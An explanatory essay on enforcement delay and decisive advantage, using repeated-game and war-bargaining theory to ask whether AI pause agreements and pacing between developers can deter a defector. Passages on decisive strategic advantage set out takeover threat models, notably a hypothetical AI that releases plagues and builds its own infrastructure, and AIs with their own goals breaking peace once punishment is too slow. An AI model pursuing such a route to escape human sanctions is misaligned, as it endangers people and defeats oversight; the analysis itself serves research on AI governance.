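# Enforcement delay and decisive advantage: when a defector can win before it is punished

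## What an enforcement delay is and which arguments depend on it

An enforcement delay is the time between when a party starts to break an agreement and when the other parties' response takes effect. Arms control, price-fixing cartels and proposals for the safe development of AI all rely on the argument that a cheater will end up worse off because the others will find out and punish it. This argument is much weaker if the cheater can win something permanent before the punishment takes effect.

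The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has drawn up a plan under which the United States and China pause work on the most capable AI systems from 2035 to 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what happens if one of two rivals in such a pause secretly resumes work. The country that is behind keeps training and closes the gap month by month while the leader stays paused.

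Several steps have to happen before the leader's response to a breach works. Someone has to notice a discrepancy, which might be a chip count that comes up short or a site that draws more power than it should. Theத next step is attribution, which means establishing who is responsible and whether the discrepancy is a breach or a bookkeeping error. The government then has to decide what to do and impose a sanction, meaning any response that leaves the defector (the party that broke the agreement) worse off for the breach, from restarting the government's own paused program to trade limits or force. Finally, the sanction has to take effect. A restarted program needs time to regain ground, and an export ban on chips does nothing about the chips the defector already owns. The detection lag is the time from the breach until the others learn of it, the response lag is the time from then until the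 sanction works, and the enforcement delay is the sum of the two.

Nuclear arms control went through the same stages. Gan cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify START, the strategic nuclear arms treaty that Washington and Moscow were then negotiating. It separated collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. The judging stage is easy to overlook, but a government with proof of a breach may still argue for months over whether it is big enough to end the agreement, especially if ending it means returning to an arms race the government had wanted to escape.

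An agreement may hold if the enforcement delay is shorter than the response window, the time after a defection begins during which a sanction can still restore the balance. A longer delay gives the defector a window of decisive advantage. In Gan's example, a follower that attempts a breakout (a dash, open or secret, from compliance to a prohibited capability) one year into a two-year pause catches up with the leader after 8.61 months. Detection after ten months is therefore too late, although it would have been soon enough at the start of the pause, when catching up took twelve months. This comparison also allows no time for attribution, decision or restarting. However, the leader's exposure ends when the pause ends, so a follower that starts a breakout shortly before the scheduled restart may run out of time.

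### Why prompt punishment makes cooperation stable

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. With the payoffs that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), are the common ones, a player receives:

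| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

In the pause, cooperating means staying paused, and a country that advances alone gets the 5. Each country does better by defecting whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only its own choice.

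Repeated play changes this, because a player can respond to what the other did last time. How much that response matters depends on how much the players care about later rounds. Game theorists express this with a discount factor, δ, which is a number between 0 and 1. A payoff is multiplied by δ once for every round of waiting, so at δ = 0.9, ten points in the next round are worth nine points now. δ can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round.

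The simplest way to punish is grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect forever. John Nash already described it in comments on Flood's report, and Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the idea a general form, in which any deviation sends the players back to the equilibrium of the single game for good. Suppose the other player uses grim trigger. Then the two options are worth:

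- Cooperating forever: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Defecting now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever δ is ½ or more. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so the player defects. A defector gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every round after that, so a player defects only if it is quite impatient. Ray (2006), in *Repeated Games*, does the same calculation with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and gets ½.

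Two caveats apply even in this favorable setting. First, the punishers must want to punish, a requirement that Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) put at the center of their analysis in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Grim trigger meets this requirement, since the best reply to someone who always defects is to defect as well. A sanction that hurts the punisher as much as the defector might not. Second, "defect forever" is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the arithmetic shows that cooperation can last once it exists, but not that the parties will ever reach it.

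Both the 30 and the 14 also depend on punishment starting in the round after the defection, as it does under grim trigger. If punishment comes later, the defector collects 5 for several rounds before the losses begin, so cooperation requires more patient players. Sufficiently patient players can still sustain cooperation under any fixed delay.

A bigger problem appears if the punishment comes too late to work at all. Suppose that after a few rounds the defector is so far ahead that nobody can push it down to 1, and it goes on collecting 5 forever. At δ = 0.9, defection is then worth 50 points, against 30 for cooperating. Patience now strengthens the reason to defect, because a patient player puts more weight on all the later rounds in which it is 2 points ahead. Game theorists call this an absorbing state, which means that the game never leaves it once it gets there. Suppose instead that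 the others either catch the breach after one round, which leaves the defector with 14 points, or never stop it, which leaves the defector with 50. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting only if their chance of catching the breach is at least 5 in 9.

The problem resembles an older one about repeated games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument that rational players who know which round is the last will defect in it, therefore also in the round before, and so on back to the first. Cooperation in the repeated game needs a future in which the players can still reward and punish each other. A defector that gains an irreversible lead has in effect chosen when that future ends.

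### Four arguments that need timely punishment

In an equilibrium argument, parties will cooperate because none of them would gain by defecting, given how the others would respond. Enforcement delay can undermine four such arguments.

- Agreements between states usually have no court or police behind them, so they have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers keeping the agreement to breaking it. The economist Scott Barrett made this case for environmental treaties in 2003, and Gan holds an AI pause to the same standard.
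- Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than is possible so that safety work can keep up, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-maximizing firms would do this without a government forcing them. In one version both firms keep to the safe pace until either departs from it and then race forever, which is grim trigger again, and it gets harder to sustain when a firm can build up capability out of its rival's sight.
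- Two proposals that Fudenberg and Koh mention would keep the United States and China cooperating through the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centers. The threat deters only if a country can discover a forbidden project, and reach it, before the project produces something that can fend off the attack.
- Some people expect AIs with goals of their own to live peacefully alongside humans, because trade and legal rights would serve those AIs better than conflict. This supposes that humans, or other AIs, could still make a violation costly at the moment when one became tempting.

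*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) disputes that the race between states is a prisoner's dilemma, starting from the premises of those who want to race. If superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could defeat a great power's armed forces, then losing control of it would also threaten the country that built it, and rivals would have good reason to attack before it was finished. A state that understood this would rather see everyone hold back than race, which swaps the 5 and the 3 in the table above.

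With this swap, mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium even in a single round, and no punishment is needed to sustain it. Fear can still undermine cooperation, because a state that believes its rival is racing does better to race too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and conclude that states mainly need a way to verify each other's restraint. On that view, the speed of the sanction matters less, but the detection lag still matters a lot because it determines how long a worried government must wait to find out whether its rival is racing.

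Gan keeps the payoff order of the prisoner's dilemma, with illustrative values of 3.2 for advancing alone, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. Much of the disagreement depends on how dangerous it is to advance alone. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe in that case at 20 percent. If it rises above 34 percent and nothing else in the formula changes, advancing alone becomes worth less than mutual restraint, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. The exact threshold deserves little weight because Gan says no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and control. But the calculation suggests that two governments that disagree about the danger could be playing different games.

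### What makes a lead decisive

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that later sanctions cannot reverse it. The idea entered the discussion of AI through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". A smaller lead is enough to defeat enforcement, because a state that nobody can force back into a treaty has escaped punishment whether or not it could conquer everyone else.

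In the historical cases Bostrom considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to Katja Grace's summary of his reasoning in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Whether such a lead is large depends on how much happens in that time. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. If takeoff is fast, a project that starts it slightly behind may still be far inferior when the leader finishes.

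Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that a very fast takeoff would be enough for a decisive advantage but is not necessary. His example is an AI that is only moderately capable in most respects but is better at biological attack than humanity is at defending against it. It releases plagues, then uses drone factories it has bought legally to build up its own infrastructure. An edge in one crucial area may be enough if attack is easier than defense there and the attacker can manage afterward without what it has destroyed.

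Daniel Kokotajlo also separates speed from outcome in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He defines a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the pace, and a decisive advantage as the capability to take over the world. His earlier essay claimed that a soft takeoff could lead to a decisive advantage, but he reports an important flaw in one of its key arguments. The distinction is sound, but it does not by itself make a slow route to dominance likely.

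Grace also points out that AI could become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different owners might control different copies. In a passage he contributed to her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano adds that new technologies normally spread before a small group can exploit them alone. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A team with a hundred times the budget would need a correspondingly smaller rise.

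Katzke and Futerman say a decisive military advantage requires a leap in capability that is extremely rapid and that undermines the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They include speed because a gradual lead gives rivals time to keep up, or to interfere once they see where the project is heading. Sotala's plague scenario avoids this problem only if the dangerous skill crosses its threshold before others recognize it. The speed of progress therefore affects how soon enforcers lose the chance to respond, but they lose it only if the advantage is decisive.

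In Gan's model, whether a defector wins can depend on whether winning means overtaking the leader or being the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader never reacts. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen position, but the leader restarts on schedule and still builds that AI first, in month 39.6. This happens because a follower that has moved in front has nobody left to learn from, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. Gan nonetheless counts being overtaken as the leader's loss, which makes sense if a temporary lead is usable in itself, for instance for coercion.

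## Theory: how much delay cooperation survives in a repeated game

Under grim trigger, a defector gains for exactly one round. Real sanctions don't follow fixed rounds, so it is easier to treat payoffs as accruing continuously, in points per year. Let T be the yearly payoff from defecting while the others still cooperate, R the yearly payoff from mutual cooperation, and P the yearly payoff to a defector once the sanction has taken effect. In the prisoner's dilemma above, these are 5, 3 and 1. Each party discounts the future at a rate r, so a point received L years from now is worth e^(−rL) points today.

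### The longest tolerable delay

If the enforcement delay is L years, a defector collects T for L years and P from then on. The first L years carry a share 1 − e^(−rL) of all the weight the defector puts on the future, and the years after that carry the remaining e^(−rL). Defection does not pay as long as the weighted average is no better than cooperating:

(1 − e^(−rL))T + e^(−rL)P ≤ R

Collecting the terms in e^(−rL) gives e^(−rL) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), and taking logarithms gives the longest delay that cooperation can survive:

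L ≤ (1/r) · ln[(T − P)/(T − R)]

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the fraction in the brackets is 4/2, and its logarithm is about 0.69. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, cooperation therefore survives any delay up to about 13.9 years. The limit is this long because the defector gains 2 points a year during the delay and then loses 2 points a year forever, and at 5 percent the years after the first 13.9 carry half of the total weight. This ½ is the same threshold that δ had to reach under grim trigger, but it now applies to discounting over the whole delay instead of one round.

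The tolerable delay is sensitive to impatience and to the size of the temptation:

| Discount rate | Longest delay if T = 5 | Longest delay if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69 years | 25 years |
| 5% a year | 13.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 20% a year | 3.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% a year | 1.4 years | 6 months |

A government can have a discount rate of 20 percent without being short-sighted. If it discounts at 5 percent a year and sees a 15 percent chance each year that the relationship will end for unrelated reasons, its effective rate is about 20 percent.

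Cooperation can survive a delay of any length if the discount rate is low enough. A 30-year delay requires a rate of no more than 2.3 percent. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder 2009) proves a general version of this result. In its model, every player sees every other player's choices accurately but after a fixed lag, which can differ from pair to pair. Sufficiently patient players can still sustain everything they could without the lags, but some impatient players cannot.

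Kinateder's example has three players. Each gets 3 if all cooperate, and a lone defector gets 4. The defector's payoff falls to 2 when one of the others stops cooperating and to 1 when both do. If all players see each other's choices immediately, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/3. If two of the players see each other's choices one round late, those two need about 0.41. A longer lag raises this requirement, but never above ½, because the third player still sees the defection immediately and its response alone cuts the defector's payoff to 2, below the 3 from cooperating. If no player responded early, the requirement would climb toward 1 as the lag grew. A weak sanction that arrives early can therefore provide much of the deterrence of a full sanction that arrives late.

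### News that comes late, garbled or not at all

Kinateder's players know when the news will come. In *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) instead allowed the lag to be random and private, so a player does not know whether the others have already seen what it has seen. They asked whether the folk theorem, the central result on repeated games, still holds. In a standard form, given by Fudenberg and Maskin, the theorem is that sufficiently patient players can sustain, as an equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that leave each of them better off than the worst the others can force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that worst payoff is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less.

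The easiest case is when every lag has a known upper limit. If the players move once a month and all news arrives within eleven months, they can treat the game as twelve separate games, one made up of all the Januaries, one of all the Februaries, and so on. A player's move in January depends only on what happened in earlier Januaries, which everyone has heard about by then. Each game therefore works like an ordinary repeated game with no lag and one round a year. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that they could sustain in the ordinary game, but they need to be more patient than they would be there. In the prisoner's dilemma, the monthly discount factor has to be at least 0.944, which compounds to ½ over a year.

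If lags have no upper limit, the players can still wait until the news has very probably arrived. Fudenberg and colleagues proved folk theorems for this case under conditions that a treaty negotiator might find demanding:

- With two players, the news must be almost perfectly accurate when it comes, and the chance that it never comes must be small.
- With more players and noisier news, the players must also be able to talk to each other every round without delay, and the evidence must make it possible to tell one player's deviation from another's. A player who has heard nothing must also think it unlikely that all the others have heard nothing either, because otherwise the players may lack a reason to report truthfully.

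In the paper, every piece of news also includes the date of the action it reports. Its example is two friends who exchange gifts by mail, where the postmark shows when each gift was sent. An inspector who finds an undeclared data center may not know whether the cheating began last month or three years ago. The start date matters little if the sanction is the same in either case, but it matters a lot to a government trying to work out whether it still has time to respond.

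Slow reporting can even help cooperation. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compared three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter lag before accumulated information reaches the players. When players can see exactly what the others do, the three changes are equivalent. When the evidence is noisy, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but shorter periods and shorter reporting lags hurt it if the interest rate is already low.

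A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an alarm goes off in 10 percent of months when a party complies and in 30 percent of months when it cheats, and the party gains g from a month of cheating. If the others punish every alarm, each punishment has to reduce the party's payoff by 5g to deter cheating, because cheating raises the chance of an alarm by only 20 percentage points. A party that always complies then loses an average of 0.5g a month to false alarms.

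If the others instead open the records once a quarter and punish only when the alarm went off in all three months, cheating in one month raises the chance of punishment from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, so deterring it takes a punishment of 500g. The compliant party again loses 0.5g on average, but per quarter instead of per month, because a single threat now deters cheating in all three months. The threat is also more than enough to deter cheating in two or three of the months. But a party must have 500g to lose, so the result needs patient players with a valuable future together.

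So there is a real case for not reacting to every discrepancy. It assumes that the partnership is in the same position after the quarter as before it. The lag theorems all likewise assume that next year's possible payoffs are the same as this year's, whatever anyone did before the news arrived.

### What instant reaction would achieve

As L shrinks to zero, so does the gain from defecting, and cooperation can be sustained at any discount rate. Theorists had some trouble formalizing this case because a strategy such as "defect as soon as the other player defects" requires a next moment at which to respond. Continuous time has no next moment, since there are always others between any two.

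Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, got around the problem by treating continuous time as the limit of an ever finer grid of decision points. They allowed only strategies whose outcomes converge to the same limit however the grid is refined. For games like the prisoner's dilemma, they found that only one outcome remains after players repeatedly discard every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Friedman and Oprea (2012), who tested the idea with paid subjects in *A Continuous Dilemma*, describe that outcome as full cooperation at all times. It holds even if everyone knows when the game ends. Cooperation does not unravel backward from the end, because the final instant has no instant immediately before it.

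*Continuous Time Repeated Games* (Bergin and Macleod, 1993) reached a less encouraging conclusion by a different method. It assumes that a player who has acted cannot reverse the action for a short time, then lets that time shrink toward zero. Almost any pattern of play that gives each player at least the payoff of mutual defection is then an equilibrium, including full cooperation and mutual defection from beginning to end. Instant reaction makes cooperation possible in both treatments, but whether cooperation is the only reasonable outcome depends on technical choices that have no obvious counterpart in the real world.

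An older argument by Roy Radner, which Friedman and Oprea also describe, may explain better why speed helps. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, a player can plan to cooperate until just before the end, but to stop if the other player defects. This plan earns at most 3 points less than the best the player could have done. The player misses 2 points by not defecting one round before the other player, and loses 1 point by cooperating in the round when the other defects. Over 60 rounds, the shortfall is at most 0.05 points a round, compared with 3 points a round from mutual cooperation. Dividing the same stretch of time into more rounds makes the shortfall per round even smaller.

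The bound of 3 points depends on a player losing no more than one round's payoff in a bad round. If a single round can decide the rest of the game, a player who trusts the wrong partner in that round may lose much more, however short the round is.

### When the defector may win for good

A delay can defeat cooperation because the future is too short. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) studies two players who each have an agent at each of n locations. The locations become active one at a time in random order, and the two agents at the active location play a prisoner's dilemma once. An agent who sees a defection sends out an alarm, which reaches every location within τ rounds, and agents who have received it defect. The game is finite, but cooperation does not unravel from the end, because an agent who has received no alarm cannot tell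 how many rounds have passed.

In the notation used here, Mordo and colleagues' condition for full cooperation is

T ≤ R + (R − P) · (n − τ)(n − τ − 1) / [(2n − τ)(τ + 1)]

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and a hundred locations, cooperation survives an alarm delay of 28 rounds but not 29. With very many locations, the longest delay it survives is about 29 percent of the length of the game. Once the delay reaches n − 1 rounds, the last term is zero and cooperation fails however small the temptation T is, because T is always larger than R.

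There the length of the game is fixed in advance. To let a defector cut it short, add one possibility to the earlier formula. Suppose that, during the delay, the defector gains a decisive advantage with probability q and afterward collects W points a year forever. With probability 1 − q it fails, the sanction arrives, and it gets P. To keep the algebra short, let W start when the delay ends. Cooperation then requires

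(1 − e^(−rL))T + e^(−rL)[qW + (1 − q)P] ≤ R

which gives an upper limit on the chance of a permanent win:

q ≤ [(T − P) − (T − R)e^(rL)] / (W − P)

As r approaches zero, e^(rL) approaches 1, and the limit becomes

q ≤ (R − P)/(W − P)

This is only an illustration, with payoffs chosen for easy arithmetic:

| Discount rate and delay | Highest tolerable q if W = 5 | Highest tolerable q if W = 10 |
|---|---|---|
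| 5% a year, 10 years | 18% | 8% |
| 5% a year, 5 years | 36% | 16% |
| 5% a year, 1 year | 47% | 21% |
| r close to 0, any fixed delay | 50% | 22% |

Patience still helps a little, since the numbers rise toward the bottom row, but they rise no further. A very patient party considers only what comes after the delay, which is now a gamble between W and P instead of a certain P. If the gamble is worth more than R on average, the party defects.

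The bottom row can mislead in one respect, because it holds q fixed while the delay varies. A defector with more time should have a better chance. If a defector that nobody has stopped has a steady chance λ per year of breaking through, then q = 1 − e^(−λL), and a very patient party cooperates only if

L ≤ (1/λ) · ln[(W − P)/(W − R)]

This is the formula for the tolerable delay again, with W in place of T and λ in place of r. The limit now depends on how fast a defector can win, and no longer on the defector's impatience. At a breakthrough rate of 10 percent a year, cooperation survives a delay of up to 6.9 years if W is 5 and 2.5 years if W is 10. At 50 percent a year, the limits fall to 1.4 years and 0.5 years, respectively.

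A harsher sanction can make up for some of this. If the sanction cut the defector's payoff to −5 instead of 1, the tolerable chance of a permanent win at W = 10 would rise from 22 to 53 percent. This only works if the others would carry out a punishment that severe, and it has no effect once the defector has won.

The calculation also assumes that once the sanction arrives, the parties stay at P forever. In a contest over a decisive technology, the other parties would naturally respond to a breach by racing, and one of them may win for good. If the loser of that race gets 0 and q is now the defector's overall chance of winning it, a very patient party cooperates only if qW ≤ 3. So q must not exceed 60 percent when W is 5, or 30 percent when W is 10. Between equal rivals, q is 50 percent even if the other side responds instantly. Cooperation therefore survives when W is 5 as long as the defector's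 head start adds no more than 10 percentage points to q. When W is 10, it fails however quickly the breach is detected and punished.

None of this applies if W is below R once W is averaged over the ways winning could go wrong. Katzke and Futerman in effect argue that it is.

### Why absorbing states break the folk theorem

In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, each round's payoffs depend on a state, such as the size of each firm's capital stock or each country's arsenal, and the players' actions affect the next state. An ordinary repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

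Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, showed that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in such games too, if the game meets certain conditions. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, extended the result to players who see only noisy public signals of each other's actions. Their key assumption is that, for very patient players, the set of possible equilibrium payoffs does not depend on the starting state. This holds if the game is irreducible, which in their version means that it can get from any state to any other, whatever rule the players use to choose their actions in each state.

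Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, define a game as irreducible if no single player, including a defector, can prevent it from reaching a given state when the others are determined to keep that state reachable. Their examples include a model of competing firms whose know-how tends to grow when they make a sale and to fade through "organizational forgetting". A firm in that model can be far ahead for a long time, but it can always lose its lead.

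The proof helps explain why this matters. In Fudenberg and Yamamoto's construction, the players follow a fixed plan until the game returns to the state in which it began. They reward or punish each other only at that point, by moving to a future that is better or worse for each player depending on the signals observed in the meantime. Patient players don't mind the wait, but the game must eventually return. If one player can steer it into a state it never leaves, the others may never get the chance to reward or punish anyone.

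Hörner and colleagues also require that the evidence distinguish between different players' deviations. They count changes in the state as evidence, and in one of their examples these are the only evidence. Two players take turns of random length. The player whose turn it is either takes an action that gives both players 1 point or makes a sacrifice that gives it nothing and the other player 3. The other player can't see which it chose. If the choice has no effect on how soon the turn passes, neither player ever makes the sacrifice, and both get 1 per round. If the sacrifice makes a player much more likely to keep the turn, the timing of turns provides statistical evidence of each player's choices, and patient players can average 1.5 each. By the same logic, a shift in the balance of power can reveal a secret violation, though it may not do so in time for the violator to be punished.

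A stochastic game is not irreducible if it has an absorbing state, which the players can never leave once they enter it. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game can be written as a stochastic game with two states. The players make their choices in the first state, then move permanently to the second, where nothing further is at stake. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma can be written this way, and its players defect however patient they are.

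In a less extreme case, a defector has a 10 percent chance each round of reaching a state where it collects 5 points a round forever, and the others can do nothing to lower this chance. A patient player who keeps defecting will eventually reach that state, so it can secure an average of almost 5 on its own. The folk theorem covers only outcomes that give each player more than it can secure alone. Mutual cooperation pays 3, so the theorem no longer covers it.

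Cooperation may still be possible in some games with an absorbing state, even without the general theorem. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, allow such states and give the example of a firm whose technological breakthrough might capture a market permanently. They let the time between decisions shrink toward zero but keep the discount rate and the yearly rate of breakthroughs fixed, whereas Dutta kept the time between decisions fixed and made the players very patient. In an ordinary repeated game with perfect observation, quicker decisions and greater patience have the same effect, because both bring δ closer to 1. They differ here because quicker decisions shorten the time a defector has before the others respond, which reduces its chance of breaking through unpunished, while greater patience does not change that chance.

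Pęski and Wiseman work out which payoffs players can sustain in this setting, and these generally depend on the starting state. Two rivals may be able to cooperate if they start level but not if one starts well ahead. An outcome may also be unsustainable even if it always leaves every player with more than the others could force them down to. The players must be willing to carry out the rewards and punishments that support the outcome, in whatever state the game has reached by then, and some attractive outcomes fail that test.

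All of these theorems about changing states assume that everybody can see the current state. A secret breakout violates this assumption because the others still believe the balance is unchanged. Models of AI developers who cannot observe each other's progress drop the assumption, but their results are much less general.

### The values theory cannot supply

The mathematics does not set the values of L, q or W. The enforcement delay is the easiest of the three to deal with, because governments partly control it. They can pay for more inspectors, agree in advance on what counts as a breach, and keep a sanction ready to use. Past agreements also offer some evidence about how long such steps take.

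There is much less evidence for estimating q, because it depends on how fast a lead grows and whether the resulting lead can be made permanent. It also changes during an agreement. In Gan's pause, for example, a follower that waits a year before cheating catches up sooner.

W depends on a government's preferences as much as on facts. A government that already feels secure might value world dominance at 4 on a scale where mutual restraint is 3, and it would cheat only if its chance of a permanent win were above 67 percent. A government that valued dominance at 100 would cheat at any chance above 2 percent. The range is so wide that reasonable-looking assumptions can support almost any conclusion about whether a given delay is safe.

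A government decides whether to defect based on what it believes these quantities are. Suppose W is 10 and the true chance of a permanent win is 10 percent, well below the limit of 22 percent. If the government's advisers put the chance at 30 percent, it defects anyway. Nine times out of ten it is caught in time, and both sides end up with 1 point a year, the outcome the agreement was supposed to prevent.

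## Theory: rapid shifts of power and the incentive to strike first

In the models so far, the parties that keep an agreement wait for a breach and then punish it. But a government that expects a rival's decisive advantage to leave it unable to respond next year may act this year, even if the rival has broken no rule.

### A promise the stronger side would later break

War between rational parties is puzzling because it destroys lives and resources, so both sides could do better by agreeing to something close to the outcome they expect from fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) discusses two main reasons why they may fail to agree. Leaders may have private information about their strength or resolve, and reasons to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war, but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it and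 nobody could stop it. Better intelligence can help with bluffing, but it does not solve a commitment problem.

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period settles both periods and costs each side 0.1 once. The rising state would win that war with probability 0.3, but by the second period its chance of winning will have grown to p. The declining state can:

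- **Fight now.** It wins both prizes with probability 0.7, which is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.
- **Wait.** At best it gets the whole first prize. In the second period, the rising state can get p − 0.1 by fighting and will accept no less, so at most 1.1 − p is left. Waiting is worth at most 2.1 − p.

Peace is possible only if 2.1 − p is at least 1.3, so p can be no higher than 0.8. At p = 0.9, the declining state attacks, although both states know all the numbers. War gives the declining state 1.3 and the rising state 0.5, while a peaceful split of 1.4 and 0.6 would be better for both. To get 1.4, the declining state would need 0.4 of the second prize even if it took all of the first. That would leave the rising state with 0.6, but by then it could get 0.8 by fighting, so nobody would believe its promise to settle for less.

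The limit of 0.8 assumes that the declining state keeps everything the two states save by not fighting in the second period. In Fearon's own model, the rising state makes the demands and takes as much as its rival will tolerate. The declining state can then expect only 0.9 − p in that period, and it attacks whenever p is above 0.6.

Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, not necessarily because it expects an attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans. The rising state need not be especially greedy either, since its later bargaining position would give any government a reason to ask for more.

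### How large and how fast the shift must be

Fearon's model has infinitely many periods. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂ after the first period and war costs the declining state c once, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

At δ = 0.9, a rise from 30 to 35 percent is enough to cause war, even if fighting costs as much as a whole period's prize. This seems too easy. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces the oddity to the one-off cost, which becomes trivial next to an endless stream of prizes when the states are patient. Powell instead lets war destroy a share d of all future prizes. If Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning, a very patient declining state attacks when

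Δ(1 − d) > d

If war destroys 10 percent of what is at stake, the shift has to exceed about 11 percentage points. If it destroys 20 percent, the shift has to exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. So by this argument, two nuclear powers have little reason to start an all-out preventive war. A limited strike that both sides expect to stay limited could destroy much less, so a smaller shift could be enough to give a reason for one.

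Powell also gives a more general condition. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and declining states can each secure by force, and B the total value of everything they have to divide. Peace must break down if

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side is the increase in what the rising state can secure, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. In the example, which has no discounting, they save 2 − (0.5 + 1.3) = 0.2. The amount the rising state can secure grows from 0.5 to p − 0.1, which is an increase of more than 0.2 when p is above 0.8, as before.

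*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) uses the same condition to explain coups and civil wars, including those in which rebels fight while a government is temporarily weak. The condition also explains why the ordinary folk theorem does not run into this problem. In a game that repeats unchanged, each player can secure the same amount in every round, so the condition never holds. When a party is about to gain a decisive advantage, the game does not repeat unchanged.

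Speed matters because the rising state can compensate the declining state only from what they have to divide before the declining state's position collapses. Suppose the example gains a third period and the cost of war rises to 0.2 for each side. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.6 and then to 0.9, the declining state can get up to 2.0 by waiting and 1.9 by fighting at once, so peace is possible. If the chance jumps to 0.9 in the second period and stays there, the declining state can get at most 1.4 by waiting, so it attacks.

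Powell doubts that differences in economic growth shift military power quickly enough to cause wars in this way, while admitting that plausible numbers for such simple models are hard to find. AI could shift power faster. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one of them succeeds. That conclusion holds only if power shifts quickly and the state falling behind would lose less from a war or a strike than from the shift.

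### Striking first

The post calls such a war pre-emptive, but preventive is the better word. Preventive action aims to stop a rival from becoming strong, perhaps years before the rival could do any harm, while pre-emptive action aims to strike before an attack that seems imminent. A state may have a preventive motive toward a rival that will never attack, and a pre-emptive motive toward one that is getting weaker.

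A large advantage for whoever strikes first can rule out a stable peace even when the balance of power is steady. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated interaction does not help, because the victim of the first shot is dead and cannot retaliate.

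For states, let p_f be a state's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if the other side does. If the war costs are c_A and c_B, no peaceful division satisfies both sides when

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

Suppose two equal states compete for a prize of 1, war costs each of them 0.1, and whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Each state can expect 0.55 from attacking first, so each needs at least that much to stay peaceful. Together they need 1.1, which is more than the prize. If the first attacker wins with probability 0.55, each needs only 0.45, and a prize of 1 is enough for both. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage is another shift of power, because a state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first.

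Fearon doubts that the extreme case has caused many wars. In July 1914, European leaders apparently believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. A smaller advantage still matters because it leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept and makes a bluff or a misunderstanding more dangerous.

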